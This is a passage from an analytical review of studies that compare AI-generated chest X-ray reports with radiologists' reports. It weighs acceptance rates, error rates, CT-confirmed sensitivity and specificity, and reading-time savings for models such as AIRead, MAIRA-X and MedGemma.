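The radiologists' place in the ranking comes from EMJ's summary of the study, *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*. The readers accepted AIRead's reports slightly less often than the radiologists', yet usually ranked them first. These results are compatible because acceptance depends on whether anything in the report needs changing, while a report can rank first because of any advantage, such as tidier wording or a fuller list of normal findings. A model's reports can therefore rank first most of the time and still contain a few more mistakes.

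The error rates fit this explanation. The 2026 review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reports that readers found false findings in 11.3% of ratings for AIRead and 9.7% for the radiologists, and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. It also notes that each percentage is based on 8,580 ratings in which the same cases were rated repeatedly, so they carry less information than 8,580 independent ratings would.

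AIRead's reports caught 181 of 190 pneumothoraces (95.3%), which seems inconsistent with MAIRA-X's record. But Hong and colleagues counted only pneumothoraces that radiologists had annotated on the image, so one too faint for the annotators to notice doesn't count as a miss. The patients also differed. Half of the Mayo exams came from a set chosen for lines and tubes, and doctors often check for a small pneumothorax after placing a central line or chest tube.

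AIRead also doesn't compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, on a second 2025 study in which radiologists worked from AIRead's drafts, quotes an editorial that criticises the model for this. Its near-parity with radiologists therefore doesn't extend to describing change since earlier X-rays, which is much of the work in hospital patients.

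The cut-off matters as much as the question. In *CXR-LLaVA*, a paper about a purpose-built model of the same name, radiologists sorted 150 generated and 150 original reports on Indiana X-rays into four grades.

| Grade | CXR-LLaVA | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without revision | 51.3% | 54.0% |
| Acceptable after minor revision | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| Acceptable after major revision | 5.3% | 4.0% |
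| Unacceptable | 22.0% | 12.0% |

The model's rate of top grades was less than three percentage points below the radiologists', and the paper describes the two rates as closely aligned. But readers judged nearly twice as many of the model's reports unacceptable as of the radiologists'. This may be because the Indiana X-rays are mostly normal. A model can do well on such a set, as the fixed normal template did, and still fail badly on the patients who have something wrong.

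### Fine-tuned general models

Flamingo-CXR is old, but it is the clearest case of radiologists directly comparing a fine-tuned general model's reports with human ones. In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Flamingo, a general-purpose VLM from Google DeepMind, on radiology data. According to the 2026 review, at least half of the raters judged the generated report equal to or better than the original in 77.7% of 300 cases from one dataset and 56.1% of 303 intensive care cases. Both the generated and original reports contained clinically significant errors.

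Figures above 50% look like wins for the model, but this measure counts ties in its favour and needs only half of the raters. Suppose that the two reports are equally good, and that each rater is equally likely to prefer the generated one, prefer the original or call it a tie. With two raters who judge independently, the generated report fails only if both prefer the original, so it passes in

1 − (1/3)² = 89%

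of cases. With four raters the result is also 89%. If raters on the same case always agreed with one another, it would be 67%. On these assumptions, 77.7% is compatible with parity and 56.1% is below it. The real benchmark depends on how often raters call a tie, but 50% is almost certainly too low.

Sharma and colleagues cite a critical error rate of 18% for Flamingo-CXR, about four times MAIRA-X's 4.6%. They warn that the patients and readers differed, so only part of the improvement is likely to be real.

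Readers have rated UniRG-CXR, a newer fine-tuned general model, but without a human baseline. Liu and colleagues recruited four raters, two from the US, one from Canada and one from India. The table shows their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, beside two sets of automatic scores. Significant errors are the sum of false statements and omissions.

| Model | Overall | Completeness | Factual accuracy | All errors per report | Significant errors per report | 1/RadCliQ, Indiana | 1/RadCliQ, private US set |
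|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 3.98 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.54 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 1.62 | 1.48 | 0.89 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 1.48 | 0.92 |

As noted earlier, GPT-5 ranked last on the Indiana score but second with the radiologists, and the same switch appears when the private set is the comparison. RadCliQ probably penalizes GPT-5 for writing in its own style, while radiologists mostly don't. UniRG-CXR ranked first by both methods, but by very different margins. It was nearly 80% ahead of GPT-5 on the Indiana score, while the radiologists rated it only 0.15 points higher out of 5.

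UniRG-CXR's clearest advantage over GPT-5 was in factual accuracy, where it led by 0.55 points. It made 20% fewer significant errors but only 3% fewer errors overall, so it seems to have made slightly more minor errors than GPT-5 (about 1.3 per report against 1.1). Training evidently helped most with significant errors, although the ratings don't show how much of the gain came from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning.

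The study also looks small. The published averages fit 120 ratings per model (0.875 omissions is 105 out of 120, and GPT-5's 0.975 is 117), which could mean four radiologists reading 30 cases each. The significance tests in the paper's appendix cover automatic scores, not these ratings, and a difference of 0.15 points on so few cases could easily be chance. GPT-5's 0.36-point lead over MedGemma is less likely to be chance.

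A bigger problem is that the Stanford readers did not also review the original radiologists' reports, so there is no baseline for UniRG-CXR's average of 0.875 clinically significant omissions per report. If they had found 0.2 per original report, UniRG-CXR would look poor, but if they had found 0.8, it would look close to a radiologist. Only 12.7% of MAIRA-X's reports had any omission, but that doesn't show that MAIRA-X omits far less, because the two studies had different patients, readers and instructions, and the Stanford readers may have been stricter.

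Reader studies from late 2026 haven't filled this gap. *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a purpose-built system and a scale based on patient safety. One radiologist sorted 100 generated reports by whether their errors carried an immediate risk (such as a missed pneumothorax), a long-term risk (such as a missed enlarged heart), both or neither. A second radiologist then repeated the exercise. The scale is more useful than a general quality rating, but the radiologists applied it only to generated reports. Sorting the original reports for the same 100 patients would have shown how much risk normal practice carries. *CPVB-RG* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates another purpose-built model on 135 clinical cases. Experts judged whether its reports were correct, but the paper describes the review protocol only in a supplement.

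### How much readers disagree

Three radiologists read every report in the MAIRA-X study, so it is possible to see how often they found the same errors.

| Errors marked by | Original reports (302 errors) | MAIRA-X reports (369 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 85.4% | 79.9% |
| Two readers | 11.6% | 17.6% |
| All three readers | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Over 80% of the 671 errors were marked by only one of the three readers, and all three agreed on only 18. These figures overstate the agreement, because readers who changed the same sentence count as agreeing even if they changed it differently. Kendall's W for the overall report scores was 0.44, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

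The printed cases illustrate the disagreements. In one, MAIRA-X placed the tip of a new central line in the upper superior vena cava, a normal position. One radiologist left the report unchanged, another put the tip in the right brachiocephalic vein instead, and a third wrote that the line was looping up into the neck. In another case, the original report described no consolidation. One reader added a possible pneumonia in the right lower lung, the second added an opacity behind the heart and an enlarged heart, and the third thought the report was fine. The first two marked the original report as having a critical error.

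There are two ways to explain so many solitary marks, and they have opposite implications. Readers may be marking matters of opinion, in which case most of the errors aren't real. Or the errors may be real, and each reader misses most of them. The second possibility is easy to model. If each reader independently catches a share d of the errors, then among errors that at least one of the three catches, the share caught by exactly one is

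3(1 − d)² / (3 − 3d + d²)

This equals 82%, the overall share in the study, when d is about 0.17. Each reader would then catch about one error in six, and all three would miss 57% of errors. The model also predicts that all three would agree on 1.1% of the errors caught by at least one reader, but the actual figure was 2.7%, so some errors must be easier to catch than others.

The truth is probably a mixture. The senior radiologists rejected enough marks to lower the critical error rate by about a third for MAIRA-X and by more than half for the original reports, so many marks were false alarms. But they reviewed only cases that someone had already marked, so they couldn't find errors that all three readers had missed.

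False alarms pull the ratio of the error rates towards 1, and missed errors shrink the difference between them, so a study with inconsistent readers can find no significant difference between a model and radiologists even when there is one. The MAIRA-X study found a difference despite this, which makes its result more convincing. A claim that a model matches radiologists needs stronger support than the absence of a significant gap. The usual standard is to state in advance how large a gap would be tolerable and then show that the interval excludes it. The upper end of the MAIRA-X interval is 2.9 points, nearly as large as the radiologists' critical error rate of 3.0%, so even a study with 1,683 ratings on each side can't rule out that the model's rate is almost twice the radiologists'.

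Results also depend on who reads the reports. Residents in the MAIRA-X study marked more errors as significant than their senior colleagues did. In the study by Liu and colleagues, raters agreed least on factual accuracy, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.56 on completeness. The difference between GPT-5's accuracy score (3.77) and MedGemma's (3.81) is therefore too small to be meaningful.

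### Errors in the original reports

In every study that included human-written reports, radiologists found fault with many of them. The table gives the share that the radiologists would have accepted without changes.

| Study | Generated reports | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-X | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| AIRead | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4V (in the AIRead study) | 29.6% | 73.3% |
| CXR-LLaVA | 51.3% | 54.0% |

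Kontogeorgis and colleagues used a different rule and found 69%, which falls within the same range. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, a study of emergency patients in Seoul, blinded readers gave 13.9% of the radiologists' reports the worst RADPEER grade, 3b.

The acceptance rate for human reports ranges from 54% to 85%, which is far more than radiologists' skill is likely to vary between studies. The readers' strictness must explain part of the range, and the information they had might too. A reader can't confirm that an effusion is "unchanged" without the earlier film, which the Mayo readers had. MAIRA-X's reports were accepted more often than the human reports in the other two studies, but this doesn't show that it outperforms those radiologists. For the same reason, a model's acceptance rate is hard to interpret without a rate for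 human reports from the same study.

The gaps between the purpose-built models and the radiologists are much more consistent, at about three to five points. GPT-4V's gap was 44 points. Newer general models are much better, but no study here has measured the gap between GPT-5 or a later model and the radiologists' baseline.

Sharma and colleagues found at least one error in about 15% of the ratings of Mayo's original reports, and they think these errors also limit what a model can learn from the reports. The effect on critical errors is harder to judge, but mistakes copied from the training data are unlikely to account for most of MAIRA-X's 3.1% critical error rate, because the original reports had a rate of 1.2% after the senior review.

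Like the benchmarks, these studies don't count an error when everyone misses a finding, because every reader worked from the same kind of image as the original radiologist.

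## Reports checked against CT

A chest X-ray flattens the chest into one image, so the heart, ribs and diaphragm hide part of the lungs. Computed tomography (CT) builds cross-sectional slices from X-rays taken at many angles, which separates these structures. Checking a report against a same-day CT scan therefore uses a better view of the patient instead of a second radiologist's opinion of the same film.

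CT is also a harsher standard because some nodules and small effusions are invisible on an X-ray, yet a reader who doesn't report them is still counted as missing them. Everyone's results look poor on this scale, so the useful comparison is between a model and radiologists on the same patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a finding whose report mentions it, and specificity is the share of patients without the finding whose report doesn't.

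### Emergency patients in Seoul

The main study of this kind is *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, which Woo Hyeon Lim and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published in June 2026. It covers 478 adults who came to the emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a frontal X-ray and a chest CT on the same day. Five models each wrote a report on every X-ray, without patient history, a lateral view or an earlier film.

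Three thoracic radiologists, one to four years past their fellowships, then rated the five generated reports and the original for every patient. They had the X-ray but didn't know who or what had written each report. This produced 1,434 ratings for each source.

The study used CT only afterwards. A thoracic radiologist checked each CT scan for 15 findings, and labeling software extracted the same findings from the reports. The study therefore tests the reports in two separate ways, by radiologists' opinions based on the X-ray and by comparison with CT for each finding.

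### What the five models started from

Lingshu and MedGemma are the two general models that developers adapted to medicine. Alibaba made Lingshu by training Qwen2.5-VL on 2.55 million medical examples, of which about 13%, or 330,000, were X-rays. Google made MedGemma by combining its general Gemma 3 language model with an image encoder retrained on medical images, and trained it to write chest X-ray reports mainly on the Boston collection. Lim and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Lingshu and the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma.

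MAIRA-2 and MedVersa are the specialised models from earlier sections. AIRead is a purpose-built model with a longer commercial history. Its maker, Soombit.ai, has staff from the healthcare division of Kakao Brain, a Korean AI company. WOWTALE (2024) reported that Soombit.ai would merge with Kakao's business for KARA-CXR, the earlier report-writing product. According to BioSpectrum Asia's *Korean startup Kakao Brain launches web-based radiology report service*, Kakao Brain began developing KARA-CXR in 2022 with 11 university hospitals and large medical institutions, and built it on its own healthcare model.

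According to the Seoul study's supplement, the current AIRead uses an image encoder to mark suspicious regions and sort them into 61 categories of finding, and a language model to turn that output into a report. This resembles the separate finding outputs in CARE-X. AIRead was trained on about 14 million X-rays with reports from 11 large Korean hospitals and a number of US hospitals and clinics, about 25 times the number publicly available with English-language reports. At 2.6 billion parameters, it is the smallest of the five models, so its parameter count doesn't explain its results. The supplement doesn't name the language model, which may have begun as a general one, as MAIRA-2's did.

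The study can show how far two adapted general models still fall short of radiologists, but it can't measure what fine-tuning adds because it included no untuned general model.

### Ratings from the X-ray

RADPEER 3b is the worst grade, for an unacceptable miss. "Usable" in the table means acceptable as written or after minor revision.

| Source | RADPEER 3b | Usable | Acceptable as written | Hallucination | Median words |
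|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 10 |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| MedGemma 4B | 16.8% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 46 |
| Lingshu 7B | 43.0% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 32 |

Of the two adapted general models, MedGemma came close to the radiologists. Its rate of clinically significant misses of any kind was slightly lower than theirs (27.9% against 30.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. Lingshu did worst on every measure of accuracy, but the raters called its language clear in 88% of ratings, against 78% for the radiologists.

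The raters often disagreed about which misses were unacceptable, but the published figures limit how many reports could have received a 3b from all three. The raters split on 67 of AIRead's 478 reports, which accounts for at least 67 of its 76 marks of 3b. At most nine marks are left, so no more than three reports got a 3b from all three raters. The same arithmetic gives at most 21 for the radiologists and at least 82 for Lingshu. Lingshu therefore did worse than the radiologists even when only unanimous marks are counted. AIRead's lead over the radiologists comes mostly from misses that only one or two of the raters thought unacceptable.

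In this study, hallucination means only information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier film or a measurement in centimetres, so an invented pneumothorax doesn't count. MAIRA-2's rate was 17.4%, probably because the model was trained to use earlier images but received none. One MedVersa report included a statement about communicating with a physician.

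The radiologists' rate of 0.1% is partly a result of the study design. Lim and colleagues excluded 19 patients whose original reports contained comparisons, and left three more whose reports contained measurements out of this analysis. These exclusions did not lower AIRead's rate of 0.3%, which shows that a model can learn to write reports without these statements.

### Findings that CT confirmed

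Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity. The number after each finding is how many of the 478 patients had it on CT.

| Source | Pneumothorax (9) | Nodule or mass (112) | Pleural effusion (202) | Lung opacity (257) | Cardiomegaly (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 7 of 9 / 99.8% | 20.5% / 97.0% | 43.1% / 97.5% | 60.7% / 85.1% | 21.3% / 98.3% |
| AIRead | 7 of 9 / 100% | 36.6% / 87.4% | 68.3% / 92.0% | 77.8% / 70.6% | 86.7% / 77.9% |
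| MedGemma | 2 of 9 / 98.1% | 26.8% / 82.8% | 71.8% / 75.0% | 76.7% / 47.5% | 73.3% / 81.1% |
| MAIRA-2 | 5 of 9 / 99.6% | 7.1% / 98.1% | 43.6% / 91.3% | 51.4% / 82.8% | 72.0% / 85.6% |
| MedVersa | 4 of 9 / 99.4% | 3.6% / 98.4% | 48.0% / 97.1% | 39.3% / 86.9% | 69.3% / 87.3% |
| Lingshu | 0 of 9 / 99.6% | 0.9% / 99.5% | 21.3% / 90.2% | 16.3% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 61.5% |

Nine pneumothoraces are too few to rank the models. AIRead reported 7 of the 9 (95% interval 40% to 97%) and MedGemma reported 2 (3% to 60%), so their intervals overlap. AIRead's result is also compatible with the 95% sensitivity in Hong and colleagues' earlier test, which used radiologists' annotations as the reference standard. But Lingshu reported none of the nine, which is hard to attribute to chance, and it missed a large pneumothorax in a 26-year-old man that the other four models all reported.

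MedGemma's reports also included false positives. They mentioned a pneumothorax in 11 patients, but only two of them had one. AIRead's reports mentioned a pneumothorax in seven patients, and all seven had one.

Lingshu's reports were barely better than guessing at detecting lung opacity. They mentioned an opacity in 16% of the patients who had one and 11% of those who didn't. Opacity includes most pneumonias, which a doctor would want to know about in a patient with a fever.

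### Extra findings and extra false alarms

AIRead and MedGemma both had higher sensitivity than the radiologists on most of these rows, and both had lower specificity. A radiologist could also raise sensitivity by adding "possible opacity" to reports at random, with no gain in skill, so the fair test is whether a model loses less specificity than random guessing would for the same gain in sensitivity.

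The radiologists' reports mentioned lung opacity in 156 of the 257 patients who had it and missed it in the other 101. MedGemma's reports mentioned it in 197, or 41 more, but also produced 83 more false alarms. That is slightly worse than guessing. Adding the finding at random to about 41% of the radiologists' reports that lacked it would also catch about 41 of the missed cases, with about 76 false alarms among the 188 patients whose reports had correctly left it out.

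The table shows the same calculation for four findings. "Extra" means compared with the radiologists' own reports, and the figure in brackets is the number of false alarms that guessing would have produced.

| Finding | AIRead: extra found | AIRead: extra false alarms | MedGemma: extra found | MedGemma: extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 44 | 32 (82) | 41 | 83 (76) |
| Nodule or mass | 18 | 35 (72) | 7 | 52 (28) |
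| Pleural effusion | 51 | 15 (119) | 58 | 62 (136) |
| Cardiomegaly | 49 | 82 (329) | 39 | 69 (262) |

AIRead did better than guessing on all four findings, and by a wide margin on pleural effusion. MedGemma did worse than guessing on opacities and nodules but better on the other two. By this measure, MedGemma's higher sensitivity for opacities and nodules is not evidence that it reads lungs better than the hospital's radiologists.

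MedGemma's writing style may account for part of this. The prompt was "Describe this X-ray", and the answers had a median length of 275 words and often listed possibilities. In the 26-year-old with the large pneumothorax, the pressure had partly collapsed the lung, and MedGemma suggested that the shadow could be a mass, infection, fluid or consolidation. Software that extracts findings from such a list may well record several that the patient doesn't have, and a doctor reading it would also have trouble telling which ones are real.

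As with the fracture models, false alarms would matter more in healthier patients. If a share p of patients have a finding, and a model has sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of its positive reports that are correct is

s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

In Seoul, 42% of patients had a pleural effusion. Of the reports that described one, 68% of MedGemma's were correct, compared with 86% of AIRead's and 93% of the radiologists'. At a clinic where 5% of patients have an effusion, the same sensitivity and specificity would lower those figures to 13%, 31% and 47%. The real figures would differ, because effusions at a clinic may be smaller and harder to see, but a model that looks adequate in an emergency department could produce too many false positives in screening.

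The earlier KARA-CXR model had a similar balance of sensitivity and specificity to AIRead's. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* gives the model's sensitivity for abnormalities that need follow-up as 81%, against 59% for radiologists, and its specificity as 81%, against 94%.

### Findings that X-rays rarely show

Some rows of the CT comparison mostly reflect the limits of the X-ray. Ten patients had miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs), and no source mentioned them. Fluid around the heart was present in 59 patients. MedGemma reported it in three of them and in eight patients who didn't have it, and no other source reported it in any patient. The radiologists mentioned emphysema in 5 of 84 patients.

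Across the whole study, the original reports described 156 of the X-rays as normal, but only 78 of the CT scans were normal. At least half of the patients with a "normal" X-ray therefore had an abnormality on CT.

On a few of the less common findings, AIRead seems to have caught abnormalities on the film that the original report missed. It flagged a widened mediastinum in 11 of 19 patients, compared with 4 for the radiologists, and had 4 false alarms to their 3. It caught enlargement at the root of the lung in 8 of 10 patients, compared with 3 for the radiologists, but had 25 false alarms to their 4. The radiologists caught more lung cavities, finding 3 of 15, while AIRead found 1 and the other models found none. All of these counts are small.

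### Was it a fair comparison?

**Short reports.** Half of the original reports had five words or fewer. Korean radiologists usually write briefly, and the software counts any finding that a report doesn't mention as absent. The radiologists' 21% sensitivity for cardiomegaly therefore probably reflects what they chose to write more than what they could see, as with the Stanford reports that left out visibly enlarged hearts. A radiologist who knew that a CT was coming also had less reason to be thorough. These explanations are weaker for effusions and lung opacities, which a radiologist would have more reason to mention because they are likely causes of a patient's fever or breathlessness. The omissions also matter in practice, because a doctor who receives a five-word report doesn't learn about the findings it leaves out.

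**The doctors' strike.** From March 2024, Korean trainees were on strike, and board-certified radiologists covered the emergency department on top of their usual work. Lim and colleagues warn that fatigue may have lowered their performance. But residents had read most of the X-rays before the strike, and the results for the two groups are separate:

| RADPEER 3b | Patients | Original reports | AIRead | MedGemma |
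|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' period | 358 | 13.3% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| Board-certified radiologists' period | 120 | 15.8% | 4.4% | 21.1% |

AIRead led by 7.7 points before the strike and by 8.6 points over the whole study, so the strike explains little of its lead. It matters more that trainees wrote three-quarters of the "radiologist" reports. MedGemma nearly matched the radiologists overall, but that comparison is mostly with trainees, and MedGemma did significantly worse than the board-certified group.

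The models received only one image, while the hospital's radiologists could also consult the patient's record. This handicapped MAIRA-2 most, as in the earlier single-image test on Boston patients, but suited AIRead, which needs only a frontal image. Radiologists may also have finalised some of the original reports after seeing the CT, which would have given those reports an advantage.

According to the study's preprint, its two senior authors are the chief technical officer and the medical director of Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, and both own shares in the company. Lim, who has no ties to the company, controlled the data and ran the analysis. But the two senior authors helped conceive the study and its methods, which would include choices such as giving every model a single frontal image.

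The labeling software may recognise AIRead's phrasing more reliably than MedGemma's long lists, because it seems to come from the same group. It extends a method called CheXGPT, and four of the six names on the CheXGPT paper also appear on Hong and colleagues' paper on AIRead. The blinding can't have been perfect either, because a rater could easily tell a 275-word report from a five-word one, and AIRead's ten-word reports looked most like what Korean radiologists write.

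None of these objections weakens the evidence against Lingshu much, because it had so many misses and its raters agreed on so many of them. But the objections do make it unsafe to conclude that AIRead generally reads X-rays better than radiologists. The study covers one hospital and only patients whose doctors ordered a CT, who are probably sicker or harder to diagnose than most.

Korean specialists were more cautious about the same products. *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, by jryoungw, summarises a 2025 position statement from the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, for which 20 thoracic radiologists tried KARA-CXR and AIRead on 60 X-rays from their own hospitals. They reached a positive consensus only for health screening, not for emergency rooms. According to The Biotech Review's *Beyond the Headline*, Korea's drug and device regulator had since approved AIRead by April 2026. The version in the Seoul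 study was for research only.

### Untuned general models and pneumothorax

Most other studies that use CT as the reference test models on one disease instead of having them write reports. *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation* tested three general models without radiology training on 172 CT-confirmed pneumothoraces. Each model received every X-ray three times, along with the patient's main symptom, and the strictest measure required all three answers to be right. On that measure, GPT-4o scored 69.6% in patients over 12, Claude 3.5 64.9% and Gemini 2.0 57.4%. None of the models scored above 21% in the 24 younger patients.

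GPT-4o was right on 81.6% of large pneumothoraces in the older group and 42.2% of small ones. Results on the nine Seoul cases could therefore vary widely depending on how many were small, which is another reason not to rank the models on that row.

Every patient in that test had a pneumothorax, so a model that always answered "pneumothorax" would have scored 100%. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* used more than 10,000 X-rays, including some without a pneumothorax. GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 had high specificity but low sensitivity, and the paper warns against relying on them to exclude a pneumothorax. Both tests asked about the condition directly, which is easier than having to mention it unprompted in a free report. The models tested are also all older ones. Nobody has yet tested a current general model, before and after fine-tuning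 on reports, in a CT comparison like the one in Seoul.

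## Generated drafts in radiologists' hands

In practice a radiologist checks and signs the report, so an omission in a generated draft reaches the patient's doctor only if the radiologist overlooks it. Sharma and colleagues propose MAIRA-X as a drafting tool, although 12.7% of its unedited reports had an omission, compared with 8.0% of the original reports. They didn't measure how long radiologists take to correct its drafts or whether radiologists notice the omissions. Other teams have measured correction time fairly well, but there is much less evidence on how well radiologists catch omissions.

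### Reading time

In a reader study published in *Radiology* in March 2025, Eun Kyoung Hong's team had five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, with and without drafts from AIRead. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* gives the average reading time as 34.2 seconds without a draft and 19.8 seconds with one. The same radiologists read the images both ways, so differences in patients or skill can't explain the gap. But reading a fixed set of images for a study differs from working a shift. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that the study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with AIRead's developer.

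Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, measured how long radiologists took to report X-rays with AI drafts in routine work at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system around Chicago. Their small purpose-built model drafts a report within seconds of the X-ray. It receives the current exam, one earlier exam, the reason for the exam and the radiologist's name, which presumably helps it match their style. Radiologists used its drafts for 11,980 reports between November 2023 and April 2024, 82% of them on chest X-rays. These reports took an average of 159.8 seconds, compared with 189.2 for the same number that the same radiologists wrote just before they started using drafts.

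A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from other changes in the hospital at the same time, such as staffing. Huang and colleagues therefore also timed radiologists who didn't use drafts and found no evidence of a change among them, which makes a hospital-wide cause unlikely. Selection is still a problem, because the draft was an optional template, while the earlier reports were simply each radiologist's most recent ones. If radiologists mostly used drafts for easy X-rays, or when the draft looked good, those reports would have been quicker anyway.

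Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 20 junior radiologists to work with or without drafts. For each of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, one radiologist from each group wrote a report. The drafts came from Janus-Pro, an open general model from DeepSeek with one billion parameters. The team gave it SFT on the Boston and Stanford collections and then on 11,156 X-rays from 27 Chinese hospitals. A separate classifier also supplies it with likely diagnoses, so its drafts don't depend on SFT alone.

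A fourth study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), tested a different kind of draft at a hospital in Singapore. A detection tool suggests findings, the radiologist accepts or rejects each one, and the accepted findings go into a template. Eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays without help, then on the same X-rays with the tool at least four weeks later.

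| Study | Without drafts | With drafts | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong's reader study (AIRead) | 34 s | 20 s | 42% |
| Bai and colleagues, randomised trial | 148 s | 121 s | 18% |
| Huang and colleagues, routine use | 189 s | 160 s | 16% |
| Sridharan and colleagues, detection tool (medians) | 120 s | 32 s | 73% |

The Singapore figure is the least reliable. The team introduced the tool together with a new reading order that put urgent cases first, and everyone worked first without the tool and then with it. Two computer systems recorded the times, and the first seems to have rounded them to whole minutes.

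Detection tools save the most time on normal X-rays. In Singapore, the median time for these fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation*, a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays, a detection tool shortened readings from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when it found nothing, but made no difference when it found something. So X-rays that such a tool wrongly marks as normal are among those radiologists read fastest. The drafts in the Chinese trial also saved time on complicated cases, about 33 seconds on X-rays with three or more findings.

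### Accuracy of the edited reports

None of these studies found that drafts made the final reports worse, and some found an improvement. In Hong's reader study, the radiologists' sensitivity rose for several findings, for example from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum. AIRead, the model used in that study, is a favourable case because it had the best ratings of the five models in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*.

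In the Chinese study, five experienced radiologists rated unedited reports on 300 X-rays against the published ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Janus-Pro scored 1.57 before fine-tuning and 3.22 after, while GPT-4o scored 1.70. This is a rare case of radiologists rating the same general model before and after SFT. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain in accuracy, because the X-rays came from the same 27 hospitals as the last round of training data, and the raters could easily tell reports by GPT-4o and untuned Janus-Pro from human ones by their style.

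In the trial, reports that junior radiologists wrote without drafts scored 4.12 on the same kind of rating, and those written with drafts scored 4.36. The team's statistical test treats the 296 patients as the sample, but each group had only ten radiologists, so one or two unusually careful people could account for much of the gap.

The five evaluators also chose the better report for each patient, with no ties allowed. A majority preferred the draft-assisted report in 54.3% of cases, or about 161 of 296. If the two kinds of report were equally good, the expected figure would be 50%, and chance alone could explain the difference. A majority preferred the unedited draft to the junior radiologist's report in only 30.4% of cases, so editing the drafts clearly mattered.

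At Northwestern, other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports, half from before the model was introduced and half from after, without knowing which had started as drafts. Neither accuracy nor the frequency of omissions differed significantly, but a sample of this size could easily miss a real difference. Omissions appeared in 12.7% of MAIRA-X's reports and 8.0% of the Mayo radiologists'. If Northwestern's drafts and ordinary reports had omissions at those rates, and its radiologists had corrected none of the omissions in the drafts, a standard test with 400 reports in each group would detect the difference only about 60% of the time. With the 200 chest X-rays in each group, it would do so about a third of the time. Having several reviewers rate the same report would improve these odds somewhat.

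Huang and colleagues also counted corrections issued after signing and found 16 before the drafts were introduced and 17 with them. These counts are weak evidence about omissions, because radiologists can correct a report only after someone notices the mistake.

Results were less favourable in earlier work on Flamingo-CXR, where radiologists preferred reports written by colleagues to edited AI drafts for the Boston X-rays, though not for a second dataset.

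### First Read

The largest set of results comes from Aidoc, a company that sells imaging AI to hospitals. Its investigational product, First Read, drafts reports directly from the images. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had given First Read's chest X-ray version a Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval.

The company released the study on 30 November 2026, with results it calls preliminary from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. The figures come from the company's announcement, carried by Imaging Technology News as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), not from a published paper. In the announcement, "peer review" means that specialist radiologists graded their colleagues' reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which reports had involved First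 Read. It doesn't refer to review by a journal.

| Result | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.4% | 2.4% |

Aidoc reports 45% fewer important discrepancies on CT and 31% fewer on chest X-rays, which is 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. If half of the 20,000 cases were X-rays, split evenly between the two groups, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

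How cases were selected for First Read matters more than the sample size. If the company or the hospitals assigned them at random, this is the best evidence yet that drafts reduce radiologists' errors. If radiologists chose when to use First Read, or if the more careful ones adopted it first, these differences could account for some or all of the 1.5 points, even with blinded reviewers.

### Do radiologists notice what a draft omits?

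Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. An omission is especially easy to accept because the draft contains no sentence to disagree with.

An improvement in average accuracy doesn't rule it out. Let m be the share of findings that drafts omit, a the chance that the radiologist also misses an omitted finding, and b the chance that the final report lacks a finding that the draft included. The final reports then miss

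m × a + (1 − m) × b

of all findings. Let u be the share that the same radiologists miss when they have no draft. Automation bias on omissions means that a is higher than u.

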